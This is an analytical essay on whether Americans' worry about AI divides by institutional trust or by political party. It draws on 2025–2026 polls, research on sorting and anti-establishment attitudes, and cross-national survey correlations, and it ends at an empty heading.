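# Will worry about AI divide people by institutional trust or by political party?

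## What would it mean for worry about AI to follow trust instead of party?

Americans' concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) range from lost jobs and surveillance to the possibility that people lose control of the most capable systems. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported for the polling centre AP-NORC that by the autumn of 2026 most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten wanted the federal government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Such broad agreement is unusual in American politics and may not last, because opinions on a new subject often come to follow an existing division. That division is usually party, but for AI it could instead be trust, meaning whether people believe that the companies, officials and scientists in charge of the technology know what they are doing and mean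 well.

There are signs of both. According to Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026), populists in both parties are targeting the big technology companies. Tom Leonard, a Republican running for governor of Michigan, wanted to stop building data centers (the warehouses of computers that AI runs on) for one year and end "corporate welfare" for them. Democrats who want similar pauses doubt that AI companies act in the public interest. The political scientist Kyle Saunders puts the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders on the anti-AI side with the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. According to Saunders (2026), *AIPolitics 18*, the left-wing and right-wing critics make much the same case about corporate power and lost jobs.

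Meanwhile, ordinary Democrats and Republicans have drifted apart on some questions. Bloom and Makridis's *The Politics of AI* (2026) found no measurable difference between the parties through 2025 in how likely workers thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by the first quarter of 2026. The gap is much larger on whether AI's risks are "very serious". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so in September 2026.

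### Sorting is not polarization

*AI risk concern* is worry that advanced AI will do serious harm. The kind of harm matters because a clerk who expects to lose her job and an engineer who expects to lose control of an AI system are both worried but may want quite different laws. *Institutional trust* is confidence that a named body (the federal government, an AI company, scientists, the press) is competent and means well. A *party gap* is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the same question in the same poll. In the YouGov figures above, the gap is 24 points.

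*Sorting* happens when an opinion comes to line up with a group or a trait. Opinions can sort by trust as well as by party, though most writing on American politics is about party. Worry about AI would sort by trust if distrustful people grew alarmed while trusting people stayed calm.

Polarization, unlike sorting, means that opinions move from the middle toward both extremes. The political scientist Morris Fiorina has argued for twenty years that Americans have sorted a great deal but polarized little. His *Once More Unto the Breach* (2024), for example, traces opinion on abortion through five decades of surveys. For more than forty years, the national distribution of opinion hardly moved. The average American thought abortion should be legal in about four of the six circumstances that one long-running survey described. Until the early 1990s, the average Democrat and the average Republican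 did not differ much. They then moved in opposite directions, but these shifts largely cancelled out in the national figures.

A country can also divide bitterly over an issue without a gap between the parties. From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, the Democratic Party contained both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of civil rights, with Republicans in between. The fight over the Vietnam War also took place largely inside the Democratic Party.

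*What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (Government Executive, 2013), a reply by one of Fiorina's critics, disputes his distinction between sorting and polarization. It calls them "two sides of the same phenomenon" because Americans became more polarized as they became better sorted. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Fiorina agrees that an index combining answers on many issues now looks more polarized than it used to, but he attributes this to consistency. Someone who gives the liberal answer on abortion is now more likely to give it on race and economics too, so total scores cluster at the ends of the scale even though no single answer has become more extreme. For a single subject such as AI, the distinction seems to hold. If every Democrat were slightly worried and every Republican slightly unworried, the country would have sorted completely but hardly polarized at all.

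### A second dimension of American opinion

The case for expecting opinion on AI to divide by trust rests on research that was not about AI. In *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (2021), Uscinski, Enders and colleagues argued that the left-right line misses a second dimension, which runs from people who are broadly content with the established political order to people who see politics as a struggle between ordinary citizens and a corrupt elite. They called the attitude at the far end *anti-establishment orientation* and claimed that it was independent of left and right, so you could learn almost nothing about it from knowing which party a person supported.

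They tested this on 2,000 American adults in July and August 2019. Respondents rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Four statements measured conspiracy thinking, for example that the people who really run the country are unknown to the voters. Three measured populism, for example that ordinary people's opinions are worth more than those of experts and politicians. The last was Manichean, describing politics as a battle between good and evil. The researchers measured left-right position by party identity, self-described ideology and a rating of each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

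The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together. The answers formed two clusters, one of the left-right measures and one of the eight anti-establishment statements. When the researchers allowed the clusters to correlate, the correlation was 0.066, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. They found the same structure in March 2020, among 2,023 adults, and again that October.

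Uscinski and colleagues repeated the whole analysis without the conspiracy statements and got substantively the same results. This matters because those statements carry the most weight in the anti-establishment measure, while two of the three populist statements are rather weakly related to it, which could suggest that "anti-establishment" is just another name for conspiracy thinking.

Two beliefs used to check the measure make the account relevant to AI. One was that the richest one percent control the government and the economy for their own benefit, and the other was that a "deep state" operates in secret inside the government. People on the left were more likely to believe the first, and people on the right the second. Anti-establishment people were more likely to believe both. If worry about AI follows this pattern, the left and the right will each have their own version of the story,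 and the believers on both sides will share a distrust of the establishment.

The same orientation helped to predict which politicians people liked. For people with average values on other traits, moving from the least to the most anti-establishment position raised the predicted rating of Donald Trump from 35 to 50 and that of Bernie Sanders from 44 to 55. It had no significant relation to ratings of Joe Biden. These effects are not huge, since they compare the two ends of the scale and most people sit near the middle. Left-right position mattered more for all three politicians. But anti-establishment orientation also predicted support for QAnon, the theory that a malevolent deep state secretly controls the government, and once the researchers had accounted for this orientation, left-right position made no difference to that support.

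Applying this to worry about AI calls for caution. Anti-establishment orientation is a general view of politics, whereas institutional trust concerns particular institutions. A person can loathe AI companies and still think well of Congress. It also isn't obvious whether an anti-establishment orientation would make people more or less worried. Someone who assumes that elites lie may conclude that the companies are hiding how dangerous AI is, or that they invented the danger to make their product sound powerful.

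### Does the anti-establishment dimension move with power?

The most serious objection is that whether people are against the establishment depends on who is in power. Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino (2021), in *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power*, looked at election surveys from 30 countries. Standard measures of populist attitudes explained votes for populist parties in opposition, but not for those in government. The researchers attribute this to questions that take "the elite" to mean politicians, which are awkward to answer for people whose favourite politician is now in charge. If they are right, anti-establishment feeling, which is supposed to be independent of party, could shift from one party's supporters to the other's with each election.

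Uscinski and colleagues had allowed for something like this. In their theory, politicians can "pull" anti-establishment people toward their own end of the left-right spectrum by attacking institutions loudly enough. They called their evidence for this "suggestive", and they had no data that followed the same individuals over a long period.

Better evidence later went against independence. In *The People Who Break Things*, a lecture on mostly unwritten work, Uscinski (2026) reported that the correlation between the two dimensions had risen from about zero to almost 0.4 in six or seven years. The overall level of anti-establishment views among Americans was largely flat, but anti-establishment people had moved right, and people on the right had become more anti-establishment. Uscinski's team surveyed the same people three times in the summer of 2024 and found that the change over those months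 came mostly from Republicans who had been comfortable with the establishment and were turning against it. Opposition to vaccines shows how this shift can affect an issue. Between 2022 and 2024, its correlation with left-right position rose from about zero to 0.5, while its correlation with anti-establishment views stayed flat.

People's general tendency to be suspicious may still be less partisan than their suspicions about particular things. *On modeling the correlates of conspiracy thinking* (2023) found that neither party nor ideology uniquely predicted general conspiracy thinking once the model included many psychological traits, though both often correlate with belief in specific theories that have partisan content. The paper acknowledges that other studies have found otherwise.

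The rise to 0.4 may have happened because Republicans soured on the establishment while they were out of power from 2021 to 2025, or because they followed Trump, whose attacks on institutions grew fiercer in those years. Both explanations fit the period up to 2024, but they imply different trends after Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. If being out of power was the cause, Republicans should have become less hostile to the establishment since then, and Democrats more hostile. If Trump's rhetoric was the cause, Republicans should stay hostile as long as he keeps attacking universities and federal agencies.

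Anti-establishment people lean right, so if worry about AI simply followed distrust, Republicans would be the more worried party. In the YouGov figures, Democrats are. Either partisanship has its own effect on worry, or the distrust that matters is distrust of whoever is running AI at the moment, which in 2026 includes a Republican administration. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, lean toward something like the distrust explanation. They think the best frame for AI politics is "populism versus institutionalism", with Republicans normally cast as the populists. They think Trump broke that frame in December 2025 with an order directing the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them, because it put a populist movement on the side of the industry.

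### Three hypotheses

If worry about AI followed trust, the main division would be within each party, and unusual alliances between parties would become normal. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans against AI-powered surveillance. Sanders and Schneier observed that progressives and Trump voters have also been on the same side in local fights over data centers. Such alliances would probably be better at blocking things than at building them. Saunders notes that left-wing and right-wing critics agree on who is to blame but favor different remedies. One side supports antitrust cases against mergers, while the other supports bills to ban TikTok or to change the law on internet companies' liability.

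Worry about AI could instead divide people by party, and there are two accounts of how that happens. In one, leaders take positions and voters follow, as they arguably did on race after 1964. Saunders prefers the other, in which voters already have consistent commitments and move to the matching party once the parties make their differences clear. If leaders drive the process, Republican voters' views on AI could reverse quickly after party leaders change position. If voters drive it, they will keep following their older commitments on regulation and markets, whoever leads the party. There is already some basis for party sorting. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already divided voters along partisan lines.

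The last possibility is that worry stays broad and divides people by neither trust nor party. Sanders and Schneier describe Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating an earlier moratorium on state AI laws, as one would expect if nearly everyone shares a concern. But people also agree easily on a subject that decides few votes, and Saunders points to polling in which AI ranks well below inflation, immigration and health care as a priority. Broad worry may be an early stage of sorting by trust or by party rather than a lasting outcome.

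| Hypothesis | Polls | Alliances | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by trust | In both parties, distrustful people worry more. Among people with equal trust, the party gap is small. | Left and right populists campaign together, and AI's defenders also come from both parties. | Both parties split in Congress. Outsider candidates gain from the issue in either party's primaries. |
| Sorting by party | The party gap grows and persists among people with equal trust. | Joint campaigns break up as party leaders take opposite sides. | Legislators divide by party, and a candidate's party tells voters the candidate's position on AI. |
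| Broad worry, no sorting | Worry is high everywhere and varies little with trust or party. | Coalitions are wide, loose and short-lived. | Bills pass or fail by lopsided margins, and few people choose a candidate over AI. |

Politicians and the public can divide over AI in different ways. Fiorina found that candidates, donors and activists sort by party earlier and more completely than everyone else, so party sorting on AI should appear first among people who follow politics closely. Saunders says his map of AI factions covers only elites, so agreement between a senator and a broadcaster is weak evidence of what their audiences think.

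### Why a party gap cannot settle it

The party gap is the easiest of these predictions to check, because almost every poll reports one. But it can mislead, as some simple arithmetic with invented figures shows.

Suppose that in both parties, 70% of distrustful people and 40% of trusting people worry about AI, so party has no effect of its own. If half of each party is distrustful, 55% of each party worries. If instead 75% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans are distrustful, worry is 62.5% among Democrats (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 40) and 50.5% among Republicans (0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 40). A newspaper would probably report this 12-point gap as a partisan divide, although distrustful Republicans and distrustful Democrats are equally likely to worry. The gap is the effect of distrust (30 points) multiplied by the difference in how common distrust is in the two parties (40 points, or 0.4).

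The very same headline figures can come from a country where party does matter. Let half of each party be distrustful again, but make Democrats 12 points more worried than Republicans at every level of trust:

| Invented figures | Distrustful | Trusting | Whole party |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Party has no effect of its own* | | | |
| Democrats (75% distrustful) | 70% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Republicans (35% distrustful) | 70% | 40% | 50.5% |
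| *Party adds 12 points* | | | |
| Democrats (50% distrustful) | 77.5% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| Republicans (50% distrustful) | 65.5% | 35.5% | 50.5% |

Only the middle columns tell the two countries apart, and most published polls leave them out.

A gap between the parties can't settle whether worry follows trust or party, and neither can the lack of one. If, as before, 70% of distrustful people and 40% of trusting people are worried, and 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats are distrustful, distrust alone would put worry at 58% among Republicans and 52% among Democrats. If Democrats were also 6 points more worried than Republicans at each level of trust, both parties would be at 58%. A poll would then show no gap, even though both trust and party affect worry.

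Something close to the 12-point example has happened with real data, with education in place of trust. Bloom and Makridis found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education, and it reversed when they compared people in the same occupations and industries. Similar adjustments did not explain the newer gap between the parties, over the risk of losing one's job to AI.

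Even a poll that includes all four groups could miss an indirect effect of party. Democrats might be distrustful because a Republican is president. Party would then be causing their worry by lowering their trust, and comparing people with equal trust would hide this. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after a president from the other party takes office.

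## Do Democrats and Republicans worry differently about AI?

The Pew Research Center, which has the longest run of polls on this, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 and again in 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to answer "more concerned", according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2025). By the middle of 2025 the difference had gone. In a Pew survey of 5,023 adults between 9 and 15 June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats gave that answer (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

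Republicans' views changed more than Democrats'. Mahoning Matters, a local news site, reports that 46% of Democrats were concerned about AI in Pew's 2023 survey, which would put Republicans at about 60%. Over the next two years, the figure rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by about 10 among Republicans. These shifts are not visible in the national figure. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, from America's New Majority Project, gives Pew's 2023 figure as 52%, and Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% again in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Fiorina found that opposite shifts also cancelled out on abortion, but on AI the two parties were moving toward each other.

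Pew's question is about everyday uses of AI, not about people losing control of it. It compares excitement with concern but doesn't measure how strong either feeling is. Someone who is both thrilled and terrified should answer "equally", the answer 39% of each party gave in 2025.

Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers that autumn when asked how risky AI would be for society. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults online from 7 to 16 October 2025. They found that 85.2% of Democrats, 84.2% of Republicans and 86.8% of independents thought AI would be at least "somewhat risky". These totals could hide differences in strength of feeling, but similar shares of Democrats (48.7%) and Republicans (47.0%) chose one of the two highest ratings. Although the University of Wisconsin published the results in the summer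 of 2026, they don't show that the parties still agreed by then.

### Wider gaps in 2026

By March 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed clearly in how strongly they worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI.

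Majorities in both parties said AI was moving too quickly, but the share was larger among Democrats. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 adult citizens on 25–27 July, and 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The 24-point gap on whether AI's risks are "very serious" comes from YouGov's poll of 18–21 September.

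Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in all three polls that reported them separately, so if any group stands apart on AI, it is Republicans. Independents were at 42% in the Quinnipiac poll, 65% in YouGov's July poll and 45% in YouGov's September poll.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the pace of AI was 12 points in a July poll and 22 points in a September poll. Republicans' answers were almost the same in both, so nearly all of the difference is among Democrats. It may be due as much to differences between the pollsters as to events in September. That month, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and Donald Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

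YouGov surveys a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys and weights the answers to match the adult population, while AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and interviews some members by telephone. The two polls also seem to have treated undecided people differently. The three answers that YouGov reports (too quickly, about right, too slowly) add up to 89%, so about one person in ten gave none of them. AP-NORC's three add up to 99%. If more of the undecided chose one of the three answers in the AP-NORC poll, that alone could have changed the gap.

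Chance also affects these gaps more than the polls' published margins of error suggest, because those margins are for the whole sample and each party is only part of it. If a poll includes 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, a reasonable guess for polls of this size, each party's percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points. The gap between the parties has a margin of about 7 points (5 × √2) because it combines the error in two percentages. Comparing the gaps from two polls combines the error in four, so the margin is about 10 points (5 × √4). The July and September gaps differ by 10 points, so the growth between them could be due to chance, even though each gap is large enough to be real.

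Party labels are also a problem because people can drop them. Someone who is fed up with Trump may stop calling herself a Republican, and polls then no longer count her opinion of AI as a Republican one. The remaining Republicans will on average be more loyal, so the party gap can widen even if nobody changes their mind about AI. There is some evidence that loyalty is related to views on AI. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, 18% of Republicans supported building an AI data center in their community, compared with 25% of the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement.

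### Questions that pollsters asked twice

Only the same question repeated by the same pollster can show a trend, and the repeated questions show a modest one. In April 2025, Quinnipiac asked 1,562 adults several of the questions it asked again in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

| Answer | Democrats, 2025 → 2026 | Republicans, 2025 → 2026 | Party gap, 2025 → 2026 |
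|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 50% → 59% | 46% → 52% | 4 → 7 points |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 60% → 70% | 53% → 61% | 7 → 9 points |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 65% → 78% | 51% → 61% | 14 → 17 points |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 83% → 88% | 57% → 59% | 26 → 29 points |
| I am very or somewhat concerned that AI will make my job obsolete (employed people) | 31% → 24% | 16% → 26% | 15 → −2 points |

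Both parties grew more pessimistic in the first three rows, Democrats slightly faster. An increase of 2 or 3 points means little on its own when the margin of error is about 10, although four small increases in the same direction are slightly stronger evidence. The gap between the parties grew far more, from 8 points to 19, on whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, which is closer to a question about trust than about worry.

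The last row shows the opposite pattern, probably because the samples are small. Quinnipiac interviewed only 800 employed people in 2026, so each party's figure is based on perhaps 200 or 250 of them. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Bloom and Makridis also found Democrats more worried about their jobs by early 2026.

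The table also shows that the parties already disagreed on some questions about AI in the spring of 2025. They were 26 points apart on regulation and 14 points apart on jobs, two months before Pew found them one point apart on concern.

Opinion can also swing and return within weeks. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) tracked the share of people with a favorable view of AI minus the share with an unfavorable one. Among Republicans this was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in the poll of 1–5 October. The country as a whole rose by 10 points between September and October, from −9 to +1, so Republicans warmed to AI more than other people did. Favorability isn't the same as worry, but anyone who compared only December with September would have concluded that Republicans had turned against AI, and missed that their views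 had nearly recovered by October.

It is still unclear whether the September gaps in worry lasted past the November elections. The newest national polling is mostly about Trump. *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 26% of registered voters in a November Reuters/Ipsos poll approved of how he handled AI, but the poll did not compare the parties' levels of worry.

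### Why the gap depends on the question

In 2026 polls, the party gap ranged from 29 points to a small gap in the opposite direction. Four further surveys help to explain the range. Between 17 February and 20 March, Annenberg asked 1,330 citizens about data centers and jobs. Vanderbilt University asked whether people favored regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). In May, Fox News asked registered voters whether the public interest or innovation should come first (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on 15–16 September about whether they prioritized safety or innovation.

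| Answer | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 49% | 28% | 21 points |
| Oppose new data centers in my area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 57% | 38% | 19 points |
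| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| The public interest should come before innovation | Balara, May | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Favor regulating AI | Axios, March | 56% | 61% | −5 points |

The party gap on AI regulation depends on the question. In March 2026, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to favor regulating AI in the Vanderbilt poll, but 29 points less likely to tell Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate it. Unlike Vanderbilt's question, Quinnipiac's was about the current government's performance, so the answers partly measure what people think of Trump. Republicans are less likely to criticize the government while he is president, and Pew found in February that Democrats had become the more sceptical party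 about the government's ability to regulate AI.

Other gaps come from older political disagreements. When AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, similar shares of each party put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. But according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans cared more about growing the economy and competing with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. They would probably have split in much the same way over cars or steel. This fits Saunders's view that voters bring existing commitments to a new subject. Neither party has an established position on whether machines should obey people, so voters had no existing commitments to apply to that question.

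The data center figures mix the two kinds of question, because an AI data center is both an environmental issue and a large building near people's homes. Democrats were more opposed in the Annenberg survey, but only 28% of Republicans were in favor. By September, Republicans in the UMass poll opposed one in their own community by 52% to 18%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported from a separate AP-NORC poll that worry about AI's effects on the environment had also grown over the previous year.

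People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to slow down and risk falling behind China. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarised a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and many, particularly Trump's voters, wanted to keep the American lead. But in an earlier poll, reported in May in Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted strict regulations or at least broad principles.

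Voters were much less divided on China in a December 2025 Fox News poll. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A majority of every group preferred caution, though support for it was lower among Republicans, men and older voters. Politico's result was probably more divided because its careful option came with the prospect of falling behind, while Fox's mentioned no downside. Most people want caution, but many of them, especially Republicans, don't want it if it means falling behind.

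This may also be why pace divides the parties more than safety does. Saying that AI is developing "too fast" comes close to saying that someone should slow it down, which Trump opposes. Republicans can, at least in principle, put safety first without disagreeing with him. Still, many Republicans seem to know that their priorities differ from his. In the September poll of likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety first, but only 28% thought Trump did, and 42% thought he put innovation first.

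That poll, *Trump and AI*, doesn't name its pollster. Its method note is nearly identical to the one in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and both use the unusual method of weighting people by whether they passed attention checks. This makes the AI Policy Institute, which favors mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, a plausible source. But the Future of Life Institute, which also wants stricter rules, has published a poll in the same format, *AI Principles* (2026), so one contractor may have produced all three. Groups like these have a motive to find support for safety, but the question ("Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?") seems fair enough, and Fox found almost the same party gap with its own wording. The word "safety" is also vague, since it might mean protecting children from chatbots to one voter and preventing human extinction to another.

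### Strength of feeling

Several of the largest gaps count only people who gave the strongest answer. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, Democrats were 21 points more likely to be "very concerned" about AI, but Republicans were more likely to be "somewhat concerned", by 50% to 40%. When the two answers are combined, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned, a gap of 11 points. YouGov's 24-point gap also counts only the top answer, "very serious", so part of it is probably a difference of degree between people who all think AI is risky.

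Even people who give alarming answers may not feel strongly about AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. Opinions that matter so little to people's politics could be easy to change, so a gap between the parties in a single month may not last.

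Still, there is good evidence that a gap has opened. Republicans worried more than Democrats in 2023, about as much in 2025, and less in 2026. The 2026 result held on all the general measures (concern, seriousness and pace) and across telephone interviews, a volunteer panel and a randomly recruited panel. A 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but it overstates how many more Democrats than Republicans are worried at all. That difference is about 11 points in Quinnipiac's figures, and the rest of the gap reflects how strongly people worry. There is much less evidence that the gap widened sharply in autumn 2026 rather than growing slowly since 2025.

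The reversal since 2023 also fits the idea that people worry more about AI when the other party is in the White House. Joe Biden was president in 2021 and 2023, when Republicans were more worried, and Trump was president in 2026, when Democrats were. If that explains the reversal, the change was slow, since the parties were still level in Pew's survey five months after Trump returned to office and in the Wisconsin survey nearly nine months after.

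### Age, sex, education and income

In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, men and women differed more than Democrats and Republicans did when thinking about AI in their own lives, but less when judging the government. Women were 14 points more likely than men to be at least somewhat concerned about AI (87% to 73%), a gap slightly larger than the one between the parties. They were also 12 points more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while the parties differed by 7. In health care, the gap was 17 points between the sexes and 10 between the parties. But on whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, men and women differed by only 3 points and the parties by 29.

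Income also divides people on personal harm. In March 2026, 60% of people in households with less than $50,000 a year and 41% of those in households with more than $200,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A year earlier, the figures were 59% and 30%. The gap narrowed because the richest group became more worried, though that group is small in any poll. Income made less difference to general concern. In 2026, 40% of people in the lowest bracket and 31% in the highest were "very concerned" about AI.

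Education makes little difference to how much people worry about AI. Among people with a four-year college degree, 39% were very concerned, compared with 38% of those without one. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.1% of graduates and 48.3% of people with no education beyond high school put AI in the top two categories of risk to society. In the March poll, however, people without degrees were somewhat more likely than those with degrees to expect AI to cause harm in their daily lives (58% to 51%).

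The age gap in worry about AI has reversed, somewhat as the party gap has. In Pew's 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. In the Wisconsin survey two years later, the youngest were the most likely to see serious risk, at 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll also found people under 30 more worried than those over 60. Some of the reversal may come from differences in question wording, and Quinnipiac found little difference between most generations in general concern. The generational gap is clearest on jobs, with 81% of Gen Z, the youngest adults, telling Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

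These other differences could account for part of the party gap. Women made up 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June sample of likely voters, and they were 12 points more likely than men to be very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll (44% to 32%). Multiplying that 12-point difference by the 17-point difference in the parties' share of women suggests that sex explains roughly 2 points of the 21-point party gap. Education would explain almost none of it, because graduates and non-graduates were equally concerned. Where Democrats are the richer party, income would, if anything, narrow the gap, because richer people worry less.

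## Are people who distrust institutions more worried about AI?

Most published polls on AI don't measure trust in institutions, but academic researchers have asked the same people about both. With few exceptions, they found that people who distrust institutions view AI more negatively. The link is modest, but in studies that also measured left-right position, views of AI were more strongly linked to trust than to left-right position.

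In the largest recent survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg questioned 14,239 adults online in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" for human society. At the end, they rated their confidence in their government and in technology companies. The survey also measured left-right position with three questions, on income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for people. The paper is mainly about regulation, but its supplement gives the correlations between all these answers.

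| Correlation with | Seeing AI as a risk | Seeing AI's effects as unpredictable | Agreeing that AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in technology companies | −0.37 | −0.27 | 0.04 |
| Confidence in government | −0.26 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Right-leaning ideology | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Seeing AI as a risk | | 0.21 | 0.11 |

People with less confidence in technology companies or in their government were more likely to see AI as a risk. Based on squared correlations, about 14% of the variation in perceived risk is associated with confidence in technology companies, 7% with confidence in government and 1% with ideology.

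People who distrust technology companies also tend to distrust the government (the correlation between the two is 0.44), so the figures partly count the same people twice. I used the published correlations to calculate how each measure relates to perceived risk when the other two are held constant, which gives about −0.33 for confidence in technology companies, −0.11 for confidence in government and 0.11 for right-leaning ideology. The link with perceived risk is therefore about three times as strong for confidence in technology companies as for either of the other measures.

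The correlations pool respondents from all seven countries. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, and if they also expressed unusual confidence in their government, part of the −0.26 reflects a difference between China and the other countries rather than between people in the same country. For technology companies, the causation may also run the other way, because people who come to think AI is dangerous have a good reason to lose confidence in the companies that make it. Respondents also rated technology companies just after comparing 18 proposals for regulating AI, so many of them probably had AI companies in mind.

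### Distrust and support for regulation

Distrust of government has little to do with whether people want AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28, with India lowest at 4.77, China highest at 5.59 and the United States at 5.40. They then compared people who were alike in country, age, sex, education, income, occupation, knowledge of AI and how risky they thought AI was, and concluded that neither ideology nor trust in government shaped support for regulation. People with high confidence in government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Left-wing people scored 0.09 points above the centre, and right-wing people 0.04 below it.

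The paper reports no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but the supplement makes this result less clear. In the main model, people with high trust scored 0.133 points above people with low trust, with a standard error of 0.080. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, which is consistent with the reported result. But the supplement also contains a second model, which only distinguishes people who at least somewhat agree that AI needs regulation from everyone else. There the coefficient is 0.262, which means that the odds of agreeing were 30% higher among people who trusted technology firms. With a standard error of 0.116, a coefficient that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. The supplement's table marks both results as significant, but its asterisks match looser cut-offs (10%, 5% and 1%) than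 the ones printed beneath the table (5%, 1% and 0.1%).

Whichever model is better, the direction is surprising. People who trusted technology companies were, if anything, slightly keener on regulating AI.

Distrustful people may still be worried about AI, because worry and support for regulation are different things, with a correlation of only 0.11. An enthusiast may want rules so that AI can spread safely, and a pessimist may expect the rules to be useless. The relationship also isn't linear. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity, but people who saw it as neither were the least supportive.

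The model also compares people who think AI is equally risky. If distrust makes people think AI is dangerous, and this makes them want rules, holding perceived risk constant removes that effect. The correlations give a rough idea of its size, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers are spread (in a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average). A person who is one standard deviation more distrustful of technology companies would be about 0.05 standard deviations more supportive of regulation because they see more risk, and about 0.09 less supportive for other reasons. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a total of −0.04.

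One plausible explanation is that people who distrust companies often distrust officials too, so they may fear AI but think nobody is fit to regulate it.

### Who should make the rules

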